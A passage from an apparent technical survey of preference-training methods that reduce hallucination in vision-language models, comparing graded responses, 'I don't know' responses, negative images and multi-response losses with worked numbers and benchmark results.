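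| All pairs of S, A and B | 3 | 0.44 | 2.79 |
| S over A, A over B, B over C | 3 | 0.40 | 2.85 |
| All pairs of S, A, B and C | 6 | 0.35 | 3.17 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.57 | 2.33 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.51 | 2.45 |

Two of these versions have three comparisons each. The one with four response levels had a hallucination rate of 0.40 and the one with three had 0.44, so an extra level may help slightly when the number of comparisons is the same. Adding comparisons between the same responses had mixed results. With four responses, going from three comparisons to six lowered the rate from 0.40 to 0.35, but with three responses, going from two comparisons to three left it almost unchanged. Each of these differences amounts to five answers or fewer.

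The experiment doesn't compare one four-level set with six ordinary pairs, which could be built, for example, by using six times as many photographs. Until someone runs that comparison, AMP's results are good evidence for adding more ranked answers from several models, but much weaker evidence for grading itself.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Training a model to prefer B over C gave a lower hallucination rate (0.51) than training it to prefer A over C (0.57), even though A is a better answer than B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that narrowing the gap between two responses can matter more than improving the positive one.

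Another explanation is possible. In this dataset, A probably comes from the 13B model most of the time and B from the 7B model. The model in training also has 7B parameters, so B is closer to what it would write. Work on on-policy data suggests that positives close to the model's own writing are easier to learn from, whatever the size of the gap. The two pairs with the reference answer on top don't show which explanation is right. S over A is the closer pair and scored slightly better, but its hallucination rate was no lower than that of S over B.

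When training uses all the pairs from a set of four responses, the second-best response is preferred in two pairs and rejected in one. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so the first updates push this response's probability up overall, even if it contains a mistake.

Whether training also encourages that mistake depends on which other captions contain it. In the ranking at the start of this section, the red sofa is in captions 2, 3 and 4. If a caption gets +1 for each comparison it wins and −1 for each it loses, these captions score +1, −1 and −3. The red sofa's total is −3, so training still discourages it, if we ignore differences in the surrounding words. If only caption 2 had the red sofa, the total would be +1 and training would encourage it. That can happen in AMP, because different models make different mistakes.

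Builders who edit captions can avoid the problem by nesting the errors, so that each caption keeps all the mistakes of the one ranked above it and adds another. The nesting also sets the order, so no judge has to decide whether a red sofa is a worse mistake than five books.

But the edits have to be plausible. Zhang and colleagues also made graded answers by randomly changing 10%, 30% or 50% of the nouns, adjectives, prepositions and numbers. Training on these answers gave a hallucination rate of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for training on answers from real models. They suspect that random changes don't resemble the mistakes a model makes. Some of the altered sentences were probably absurd, a problem that APASI's single-word swaps also had.

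Another option is to record the grade as a number. Each training example in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) has one positive response, one negative response and a score for how severe the negative's hallucination is. This needs less writing than a set of ranked captions, but the score adds no new errors for the model to learn from.

### "I don't know" as a suboptimal response

All the suboptimal responses so far contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues (a different group from the makers of MMHal-Bench) instead use an admission of ignorance as the suboptimal response. Their 2025 method, ESA-PO (Enhancing Self-Awareness Preference Optimization), deals with image-quality questions about blur, noise, lighting, colour and composition. They argue that hallucinations arise partly because models can't tell what they know from what they don't.

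The dataset starts from people's written descriptions of image quality. GPT-4o turned many of these into questions and answers, with as many "yes" answers as "no". The correct answer is the positive response, and the other two responses come from it:

1. Hide part of the correct answer.
2. Have a model fill the gap without seeing the image. The result is the negative response.
3. Put "I don't know" in the gap instead. The result is the suboptimal response.

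Suppose the correct answer is "The dog is in focus, but the books are blurred", and the procedure hides "blurred". The model might fill in "sharp", producing a plausible negative. The suboptimal response would keep the statement about the dog and replace the one about the books with "I don't know".

The model can also guess correctly without the image. If the hidden part is a "yes" or a "no", a blind guess should be right about half the time. The same answer would then rank both above and below "I don't know", a contradiction like the cycles in human rankings. Sun and colleagues don't describe a step that removes these cases. Anyone who copies their method should discard any filled-in answer that matches the original.

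The finished dataset has about 200,000 examples with three responses each. But only one of the three is hallucinated, because the middle response, "I don't know", contains no false claim about the image. The dataset therefore covers errors no better than ordinary preference pairs do. The middle response gives the model something acceptable to say when it can't answer, which is a different aim from AMP's.

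### Right, refused and wrong answers

Sun and colleagues test the method on 2,990 multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know" as an option. When the model chooses that option, they remove it and ask again. If the model then answers incorrectly, its original refusal counts as appropriate. If it answers correctly, it had refused a question it could have answered.

Before training, the model answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and aptly refused 0.6%. Afterwards it answered 81.3% correctly and aptly refused 6.8%.

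These two figures leave out the wrong answers and the unnecessary refusals, but the paper's other measures make it possible to work them out. On yes/no questions, the trained model got 83.33 out of 100 right, and 87.48% of the answers it gave were correct. It therefore answered $83.33/0.8748 \approx 95.3$ questions and refused 4.7. Of the refusals, 3.7 were apt, so 1.0 was unnecessary. The remaining 11.9 answers were wrong. The same calculation for the other question types gives:

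| Per 100 questions | Right | Apt refusals | Unnecessary refusals | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, before | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.4 |
| Yes/no, after | 83.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| "What", before | 76.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| "What", after | 83.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| "How", before | 68.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 31.3 |
| "How", after | 77.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 11.8 |

On yes/no questions, wrong answers fell by 14.5 per 100 questions. About two thirds of that drop came from more right answers and one third from refusals. The model mostly refused yes/no questions it would have got wrong. When forced to answer them, it got about a fifth right, compared with half for random guessing. But on "how" questions, such as how sharp an image is, nearly a third of the refusals were unnecessary.

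The rate of apt refusals means little on its own, because a model that can answer fewer questions correctly has more opportunities to refuse aptly. InternLM-XComposer2, one of the models compared, aptly refused 7.1% of all the questions, slightly more than the trained model, but answered only 51.5% correctly.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the middle response. Sun and colleagues also added two vision modules to the model, one for the most noticeable parts of the image and one for image quality. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers before preference training. They tested versions with one part missing, and combining their figures across the question types gives these totals:

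| Version | Right (%) | Apt refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.8 | 0.6 |
| No fine-tuning before preference training | 74.2 | 3.6 |
| No image-quality module | 77.8 | 5.2 |
| No module for noticeable regions | 77.6 | 5.7 |
| Full method | 81.3 | 6.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the gain in correct answers shrank from 8.5 points to 1.4, but nearly half of the gain in appropriate refusals remained. That fits the middle response's purpose of teaching the model when to say "I don't know". The table has no version with fine-tuning alone, so it can't show how much preference training adds to a fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues also compared ESA-PO with plain DPO and two DPO variants. They report that ESA-PO improved self-awareness more, though they chart only some of the measures.

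### When a refusal should rank above an answer

ESA-PO always ranks the correct answer first, "I don't know" second, and the hallucinated answer last. This order suits questions with a single answer, but many responses are partly right.

Suppose a caption gains one point for each correct claim and loses $c$ points for each false one. The faithful caption makes three correct claims, about the dog, the sofa's colour and the books, so it scores 3. The caption with the red sofa scores $2-c$. "I don't know" makes no claims, so it scores zero, which is better than the red-sofa caption only if $c$ is greater than 2, meaning that a false claim does more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. That could be true in medical imaging, but it seems unlikely for holiday photographs.

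Leaving out the colour scores 2 whatever the value of $c$. The best suboptimal response for a description therefore usually withholds only the doubtful detail, as in "A brown dog lies on a sofa with three books to its left; I can't tell what colour the sofa is." ESA-PO's procedure can produce such responses because it replaces only the hidden part of the answer. Ranking complete refusals above partly right captions may train the model to stop describing difficult images.

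The ranking should also depend on what the model knows. With the same scoring, an answer that is right with probability $p$ is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which beats a refusal only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer if it is more likely than not to be right. With $c=4$, it should be at least 80% sure before answering.

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs with such a threshold. Its questions need outside knowledge about what a clear picture shows, such as where a landmark is. The model answers each question ten times. If at least 70% of the answers are right, the question counts as known, and the correct answer becomes the positive response with a refusal as the negative. Otherwise, the refusal becomes the positive response, and the model's most confident wrong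 answer becomes the negative. In the formula, a 70% threshold means that the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.3 times the reward for a right one.

The question about the dog photograph might be what breed the dog is. Training should discourage "I don't know" if the model names the right breed nine times out of ten, and encourage it if the model succeeds only three times out of ten. ESA-PO would rank the correct breed first in both cases, and the model might learn to name breeds it can't reliably recognise.

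About 60% of the 20,000 training questions were known and 40% unknown. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 test questions, as a percentage of all questions. In the last two columns, the prompt also included two examples and an instruction to say "I don't know" when necessary.

| Training | Right, plain prompt | Apt refusals, plain prompt | Right, with instruction | Apt refusals, with instruction |
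|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the positives | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

(CPO and ORPO are preference losses that don't need a reference model.)

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, but the model then gave 11 fewer right answers per 100 questions with the plain prompt and 18 fewer with the instruction. DPO kept the right answers but added few refusals. This may be because nearly the same refusal text is the negative response in 60% of the pairs and the positive response in 40%, so the data discourages refusing more often than it encourages it. A builder who wants more refusals could try including more unknown questions.

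Song and colleagues rank the methods by adding the two percentages. By that measure, fine-tuning is best with the plain prompt, at 67.1%. But the sum counts an apt refusal as much as a right answer, and most users probably wouldn't value them equally, so the two figures are more informative separately.

For some questions, the best response is to decline to answer, as with "What colour is the cat on the sofa?" when there is no cat. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models before and after several kinds of training, using 900 questions that the image can't settle, including some with false premises. They found that the same kind of data can affect models very differently. DPO raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 34.7% to 88.7%, but that of InternVL3-8B only from 26.6% to 31.1%.

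Instructing a model to refuse may be enough, without any training. When Suresh and colleagues told the untrained models to refuse if the image lacked sufficient evidence, refusals rose by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. For InternVL3-8B, the instruction worked much better than DPO with the plain prompt.

A model that refuses more often doesn't always refuse better. After DPO, up to 24.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses combined a refusal with an attempt to answer, as did up to 33.2% of InternVL3-2B's after ORPO. None of the trained models refused when simply asked to explain what was in each of 176 images. This rules out the most basic kind of over-refusal, but these requests are far easier than answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones.

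Searching for a phrase like "I can't tell" is not a reliable way to count these mixed responses as refusals. "I can't tell what colour the sofa is, but it looks red" still makes an unsupported claim, while "I can't tell what colour the sofa is, but the dog is brown" is a good partial answer. A builder needs to check each claim separately, both in the suboptimal responses used for training and in the trained model's output.

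## Contrasting the right image with several wrong ones

A builder can also keep the good response and change the image. For the dog photograph, training would make "A brown dog lies on a blue sofa with three books to its left" more probable with the right photograph than with a negative image, such as a photograph of a cat on a red sofa. The main argument for using negative images is that a model can learn from pairs of responses without using the image.

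### Learning the preference without the image

In their 2024 paper on mDPO, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

To see how this can happen, suppose the implicit reward has two parts, one that depends only on the text and one that also depends on the image:

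$$\hat r(m,q,y) = a(q,y) + b(m,q,y).$$

DPO can lower its loss through $a$ alone. The model may become more likely to write "dog" and less likely to write "cat" after "A brown", whatever the photograph shows.

There is also evidence that models make too little use of the image before any preference training. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. They measured it for 1,000 captions, each with no image, with a matching photograph and with a contradicting one. On average, perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching photograph. A short caption may be an unusual reply to a photograph, which could explain why both photographs raised perplexity, but not why the matching one raised it more.

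mDPO adds a comparison in which only the image differs. With $m_w$ for the right image and $m_l$ for a damaged copy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,q,y_w)\big).$$

The question and the response are the same on both sides, so $a$ cancels. Only a change in how the response depends on the image can lower this loss.

However, the normalizing term $Z$ in the derivation of DPO cancels only if both sides share the same image. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out that with two images, $\beta \log \frac{Z(m_w,q)}{Z(m_l,q)}$ remains, and the loss ignores it. This shifts the target for each example by an unknown amount. When they trained on image comparisons alone, the average benchmark score was 0.56 to 1.97 points lower than with plain DPO. Plain DPO also compares responses rather than images,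 so the missing term may not explain the whole gap.

### The anchor and mDPO's results

The full mDPO loss adds the image comparison and an anchor to plain DPO. The anchor counteracts DPO's tendency to make the positive response less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = 0.$$

In the background section's two cases with equal DPO loss, the faithful caption's implicit reward was +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second. The anchor loss is 0.60 and 0.80 respectively, so it favours the model that made the faithful caption more likely. The anchor loss doesn't guarantee a positive reward, because the other parts of the loss can outweigh it.

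| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 0.58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 0.56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 0.42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 0.57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 0.65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 0.54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

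Bunny's Cover fell by eight points, so part of its improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's Cover hardly changed while its Hal score fell by ten points.

The image comparison contributed more than the anchor. Removing the comparison raised Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%.

The improvement also varied a lot by error type. On MMHal-Bench's questions about things that aren't in the image, Bunny's score out of six was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. These questions account for about half of mDPO's overall gain over DPO. On attribute questions, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. Each type has only 12 questions, but the pattern is plausible because mDPO damages the image by cropping it, which can remove an object but can't change its color.

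### More detailed text comparisons, and ways to damage an image

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines the image comparison with comparisons of the two responses at three levels. (A different group developed HDPO.) The first two are plain DPO on whole responses and a version that gives extra weight to the words that differ, using the formula from RLHF-V.

The third level works token by token. For each response, it adds up how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's:

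$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,q,y_{<t})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \mathrm{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l).$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the term as a constant, so the formula as printed only pushes the model away from the reference model on the negative response.

All three levels use the same two responses, so they don't cover any more errors. If the negative response doesn't miscount the books, reweighting its words won't add that error.

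Fu and colleagues trained on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs, with a noisy copy of each image as the negative image. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.6-7B's responses with a hallucinated object was 14.1% before training, 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. For Muffin 13B, the figures were 21.5%, 13.1% and 6.2%. LLaVA's Cover on AMBER fell from 61.0 to 57.8.

The parts of CHiP worked much better together than separately. Adding only the image comparison to DPO reduced LLaVA's rate from 11.0% to 9.8%, and adding only the two finer text levels reduced it to 9.2%. On a 300-item test, these reductions amount to four to six responses.

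Both groups tried several kinds of negative image. The table shows the results on Object HalBench, as the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object:

| Negative image | mDPO, Bunny-v1.0-3B | CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No image comparison | 40.3 | 9.2 |
| Random other image | 40.7 | 10.9 |
| Black image | – | 9.4 |
| Rotated copy | – | 7.8 |
| Cropped copy | 27.0 | 5.8 |
| Noisy copy | – | 4.9 |

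A random photograph was no better than leaving out the image comparison. A photograph of a street has so little in common with the dog caption that the model can tell they don't match without checking for the sofa or the books. The useful copies kept part of the original content. Fu and colleagues found that adding noise worked best at a middle setting, 500 steps of the noising process used in diffusion models. With fewer steps, the copy may still show everything in the caption.

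Cropping has the same risk. Wang and colleagues describe their best version as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean that the crop removes up to a fifth of the image or keeps up to a fifth. If four fifths remain, the dog, sofa and books may all still be visible, and training would then penalise a true caption. Checking the code before copying the method could settle how much of the image the crop keeps.

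### Selecting three images that differ from each other

Li and colleagues, who gave the green-apple example, use three negative images for each positive one in their method, MISP-DPO. (They aren't the makers of POPE.) The positive images come from the RLHF-V dataset and the candidates from the MSCOCO training set. The selection has five steps:

1. CLIP turns the positive image into a vector $h_v$ and the prompt into a vector $h_t$. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a long vector $e$. The same is done for each candidate image with the same prompt.
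2. Subtracting a candidate's vector from the positive image's vector gives a difference vector, $d_i = e(m_w,q) - e(m_i,q)$.
3. A sparse autoencoder breaks the difference into parts. This is a small network whose encoder $E$ turns $d_i$ into 128 activations, most of them near zero, and whose decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $d_i$ from them. Ideally, each activation stands for one kind of difference, such as the object, colour or layout.
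4. Each candidate gets a score, which is higher if the autoencoder rebuilds the difference poorly and if the activations are large:

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert d_i - D(E(d_i)) \rVert^2}{\text{largest such error}} + \frac{\lVert E(d_i) \rVert_1}{\text{largest such sum}}.$$

5. A program picks the images one at a time. With $S$ for the images already picked and $w$ for the weight on variety, the next one has the highest value of

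$$s_i + w \min_{j \in S}\big(1 - \cos(E(d_i), E(d_j))\big).$$

The last term is near zero for a candidate that differs from the positive image in the same way as one already picked. Here is the calculation for the dog photograph with four invented candidates, three invented activations and $w = 1$:

| Candidate | Activations (animal, colour, position) | Score | Value at second pick | Value at third pick |
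|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on the blue sofa | 1, 0, 0 | 1.2 | picked first | – |
| Kitten on the blue sofa | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dog on a red sofa | 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 2.00, picked | – |
| Dog with the books on its right | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.80, picked |

The three images with the highest scores are the cat, the kitten and the red sofa, but the variety term replaces the kitten with the photograph that has the books on the wrong side.

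Real candidates usually differ from the right image in more than one detail, because MSCOCO is unlikely to contain this dog on this sofa with only the books moved. Both parts of the score also tend to rise as a candidate differs more from the right image, so the method may favour images that differ in many ways at once. In a published example with a fruit cake, the selected negatives include other kinds of cake, sandwiches and scenes where the cake isn't the main subject.

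The selection also uses only the images and the prompt, not the positive response. If the prompt is "Describe the image" and the caption mentions the sofa's colour, the program selects negative images without taking that detail into account. Short answers are riskier. If the question is "Is there a dog?" and the answer is "Yes", any other photograph with a dog also fits, and using it as a negative image penalises a correct answer. A builder could have a multimodal model check whether the response fits each candidate image, and discard the images it fits.

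### What the selected images add

MISP-DPO's loss ranks the right image above all three negative images at once, with a formula that the next section explains. Beyond the LLaVA-1.5-7B averages given earlier, Li and colleagues report results for two more baselines and two Qwen models (average percentage improvement over the untrained model, across nine scores):

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
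|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.1 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| mDPO | 0.2 | −1.2 | 10.5 |
| CHiP | 5.6 | −1.3 | 11.8 |
| Three random images | 22.2 | −0.4 | 8.6 |
| Three selected images | 30.1 | 5.4 | 19.9 |

On both Qwen models, training with three selected images worked best, while training with three random images did worse than plain DPO. The choice of images therefore mattered on every model, including LLaVA.

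For its wrong images, another comparison used the three candidates most similar to the positive image. With these, Qwen2.5-VL-3B hallucinated in 19 of 96 answers on MMHal-Bench, compared with 16 for random images and 13 for selected ones. The 7B model hallucinated in 12, 16 and 11 answers, respectively. Similarity alone is therefore an unreliable way to choose wrong images.

These results don't show how much of the gain comes from variety, because the selected images differ from random ones in both score and variety. Training on the three highest-scoring images, without the variety term, would separate the two effects.

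A separate test varied the number of selected images. Three gave better results than one or two, more than three brought no further benefit, and five lowered the HallusionBench score. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra images were redundant or of low quality. This is likely, because greedy selection takes the most useful candidates first. But the test didn't hold the total number of images constant.

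There are several reasons to read the averages with caution:

- *The text side still has one negative response.* Only the images vary, so the results are weak evidence about using several negative responses.
- *The baselines used different settings.* Li and colleagues trained mDPO and CHiP for three epochs, as in the original papers, and used $\beta = 0.1$ for mDPO but 0.5 for their own method. In their own tests, MISP-DPO did worse at 0.1 than at 0.5, so mDPO's low results may partly reflect that choice. The comparison between random and selected images avoids this problem, because both use the same method.
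- *One score can dominate the average, as on LLaVA.* On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about three quarters of the 5.4% gain comes from the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where plain DPO did equally well.

The average is least reliable for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its reward on WildVision, a test based on user preferences, was −0.1 before training and 7.5 after DPO. Dividing the change by 0.1 gives an improvement of 7,600%, which would push the average above 800%. The published average is 13.1%, so it can't be a plain average of percentage changes, and the WildVision score must have been handled differently. Without WildVision, the average gains are 4.1% for DPO, 5.1% for random images and 8.9% for selected ones. Selected images still do best, but random images now beat DPO, whereas they do worse than DPO in the published averages.

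### Retrieved and edited images

A negative image can also help generate the negative response. *Re-Align* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a good response and masks the words for objects, attributes and relations. It then retrieves a similar photograph from the training set and has a model fill the gaps based on that photograph. If the photograph shows a cat on a red sofa, the result might be "A brown cat lies on a red sofa with three books to its left". Training uses the completed text as the negative response and the retrieved photograph as the negative image.

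The gains from the image comparison were small. On the random subset of POPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 88.14 before training, 88.18 with DPO on the same data, and 88.65 with the image comparison added. On the adversarial subset, it scored slightly lower with the image comparison than with DPO alone. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B improved more on the random subset, from 88.93 with DPO to 90.55 with the image comparison.

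Wu and colleagues object to damaged images because a model can detect the damage itself, and could learn to make every caption less likely when the image is noisy, without using the sofa's colour. Their method, S-VCO, uses pairs of images with one meaningful difference, each with its own correct caption. For the dog photograph, an editor would turn the sofa red and write a caption for the red sofa.

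The loss trains each caption's implicit reward to be higher with the matching image than with no image, and higher with no image than with the contradicting one. S-VCO then swaps the roles, so the edited photograph is the right image for the red-sofa caption. If the editing leaves a slight blur, making all captions less likely with blurred photographs would lower the loss for the first caption but raise it for the second.

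The dataset has about 11,000 pairs that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a position. A filter finds pairs that are hard for a multimodal model by keeping synthetic pairs that CLIP represents as similar but DINOv2, a vision-only model, represents as different. MISP-DPO also uses CLIP to measure differences, so it may overlook those that CLIP represents poorly.

On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 57% before training, 53% after DPO on this dataset's response pairs and 46% after S-VCO. For LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, the figures were 46%, 38% and 35%. Most of the second model's gain therefore came from better response pairs, without any negative image. When S-VCO was run without the swapped roles, the second model's rate was 39%.

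*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) still makes negative images with 500 steps of noise, alongside enhanced versions of the originals. *HII-DPO* (2026) alters images so that they induce hallucinations, then samples both the positive and the negative response from the model being trained. Both responses are to the same altered image, so the pair contrasts only the responses.

Deng and colleagues return to small edits. A planning model chooses one detail to change, an image editor changes it, and the planning model checks the result. The method also shows both images together, with an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The two responses then have the same input, so $Z$ cancels again.

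Compared with images generated from text descriptions, these edited images raised the average benchmark score for every method tested, including DPO, mDPO and S-VCO, but only by 0.08 to 1.23 points. The edited images were also much closer to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 94.7, compared with 72.9 for the generated images.

The edits cover the error types unevenly. Of the 19,453 examples, 10,632 change an attribute, 7,993 change whether something is present, and only 828 change a relation. Training LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B on them with the two-image method raised its AMBER score from 80.0 to 82.2 on attributes and from 89.0 to 92.7 on existence, but lowered it from 74.5 to 70.5 on relations. Deng and colleagues suggest that the shortage of relation edits is partly responsible. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B's relation score also fell,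 from 76.0 to 73.2, when they used the generated images.

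## Choosing a loss for more than two responses

Plain DPO compares two responses, so a builder with four responses to the same photograph needs a different loss or a way to split them into pairs. The main options all start from the responses' implicit rewards but differ in which responses they compare. This choice most affects the responses between the best and the worst.

Suppose that training is under way and the four captions of the dog photograph have these implicit rewards:

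| Caption | Implicit reward $r$ | $e^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 2. Red sofa | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 3. Five books | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 4. Cat | −0.4 | 0.67 |

Each wrong caption contains one error. Suppose also that the builder has ranked the captions in this order, from best to worst.

### Summing DPO over every pair

Multi-level DPO, the loss in AMP, adds up the ordinary DPO loss for every pair of responses. With $K$ responses in order from best to worst,

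$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Four captions give six pairs to compare. The faithful caption beats the red sofa caption with probability $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$ and the cat caption with probability $\sigma(0.9) = 0.71$. The other four probabilities lie between 0.55 and 0.65. The loss summed over the six pairs is 2.92, down from 4.16 before training.

This loss needs a reliable order for each pair it includes, but a builder can leave a doubtful pair out of the sum. A builder who can't tell whether a red sofa is worse than five books can drop that pair and keep the other five pairs.

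Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with this loss sometimes repeated words or phrases, even though the loss was falling normally. They attribute this to the problem described earlier, where the positive response becomes less likely along with the negative ones. To counter it, they add the best response's log ratio, $\log \rho_1 = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}$, to every comparison that involves that response. They add no such term to the other comparisons, to avoid making mediocre responses more likely.

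Builders should be careful when copying the formulas from the preprint. The final one puts a minus sign in front of DPO losses that already contain one, so it would train the model to prefer the worse response in every pair. The formula for the extra term also closes the sigmoid's bracket too early, which leaves two possible readings:

- *Inside the sigmoid:* $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_j + \log \rho_1)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 0.5 means that $\log \rho_1 = 5$. Even the closest comparison, with the red sofa, then has a probability of $\sigma(5.3) \approx 0.995$, so the pairs with the faithful caption hardly affect training any more.
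- *Outside the sigmoid:* $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_j) - \log \rho_1$. This amounts to adding ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, and its effect never fades. Across the three comparisons, it pushes the faithful caption up about 27 times as hard as the DPO part does.

Both versions make the best response more likely, but they would produce quite different models. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to check which version they used.

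### Ranking the whole list

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability for the complete order. It picks the best response from all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{r_j}}.$$

For the four captions, the steps are:

1. The faithful caption comes first with probability $1.65/4.54 = 0.363$.
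2. The red sofa comes first among the remaining three with probability $1.22/2.89 = 0.422$.
3. The five books beat the cat with probability $1.00/1.67 = 0.599$.

The last caption is the only one left, so its probability is 1. The whole ranking has a probability of $0.363 \times 0.422 \times 0.599 = 0.092$. Before training, all 24 possible orders were equally likely, at 0.042 each. The loss, which is the negative log of the ranking's probability, has fallen from 3.18 to 2.39.

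Sun and colleagues use this formula in ESA-PO, with "I don't know" as the middle response. They present the probability itself as the loss, but minimising it would make the right order less likely, so the loss should be its negative log.

This loss requires the builder to know the whole order of the responses, so they can't simply leave out one doubtful comparison in the middle, as is possible with the sum over pairs.

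### One positive response against a set

Often the builder knows only that one caption is right and the others are wrong. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derive a loss for this case, Softmax-DPO, in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They use it to train language models to recommend products, where the data shows which product a user chose but not how the user would rank the rest.

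They add up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the orders that put the positive response first. With three negatives there are six such orders. Whatever the rewards, the probabilities of the six ways to order the negatives sum to one, so only the first step remains:

$$p(y_1 \succ \text{all others}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{r_j - r_1}\Big).$$

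In the example, the faithful caption ranks above all the negatives with probability 0.363, and the loss is 1.01, down from 1.39 before training. With only one negative, the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{r_2 - r_1})$, which equals $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, the ordinary DPO loss.

The sum is this simple because there is only one positive response. *Mult-DPO* (2026), also about recommendations, considers preferences between sets and describes the corresponding Plackett-Luce loss as infeasible even for moderately sized sets. A builder with two good captions can avoid this by comparing each one with the negatives separately.

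In MISP-DPO, Li and colleagues apply the same formula to images, keeping the caption fixed and using three negative images in place of the negative responses. As in mDPO's image comparison, the normalising terms no longer cancel. They also leave out the minus sign in front of the image loss, although the gradient they give is that of the correct loss.

Another problem is that their formula for the weights divides each negative image's contribution by the probability of drawing that image. This is a standard correction for uneven random sampling, but the greedy selection they describe doesn't draw images at random, so it isn't clear what that probability would be. The weights derived below don't depend on this probability.

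### Which negatives get the most correction

To see what the one-against-many loss does to each caption, differentiate it with respect to the implicit rewards:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}}{\partial r_j} = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}} \;\text{ for each negative}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}}{\partial r_1} = -(1 - p_1),$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the positive response comes first. Since each implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

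$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = -\beta\,(1-p_1)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \sum_{j=2}^{K} w_j\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\Big], \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{r_k}}.$$

The factor $1-p_1$ sets the total size of the correction and is 0.637 in the example. The weights $w_j$ divide the correction among the negatives. The red sofa's share is $1.22/2.89 = 0.42$, the five books' is 0.35 and the cat's is 0.23.

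The same calculation for the other two losses gives very different results. Each number shows how strongly the loss pushes the log probability of a caption up or down, leaving out the common factor $\beta$ and AMP's extra term:

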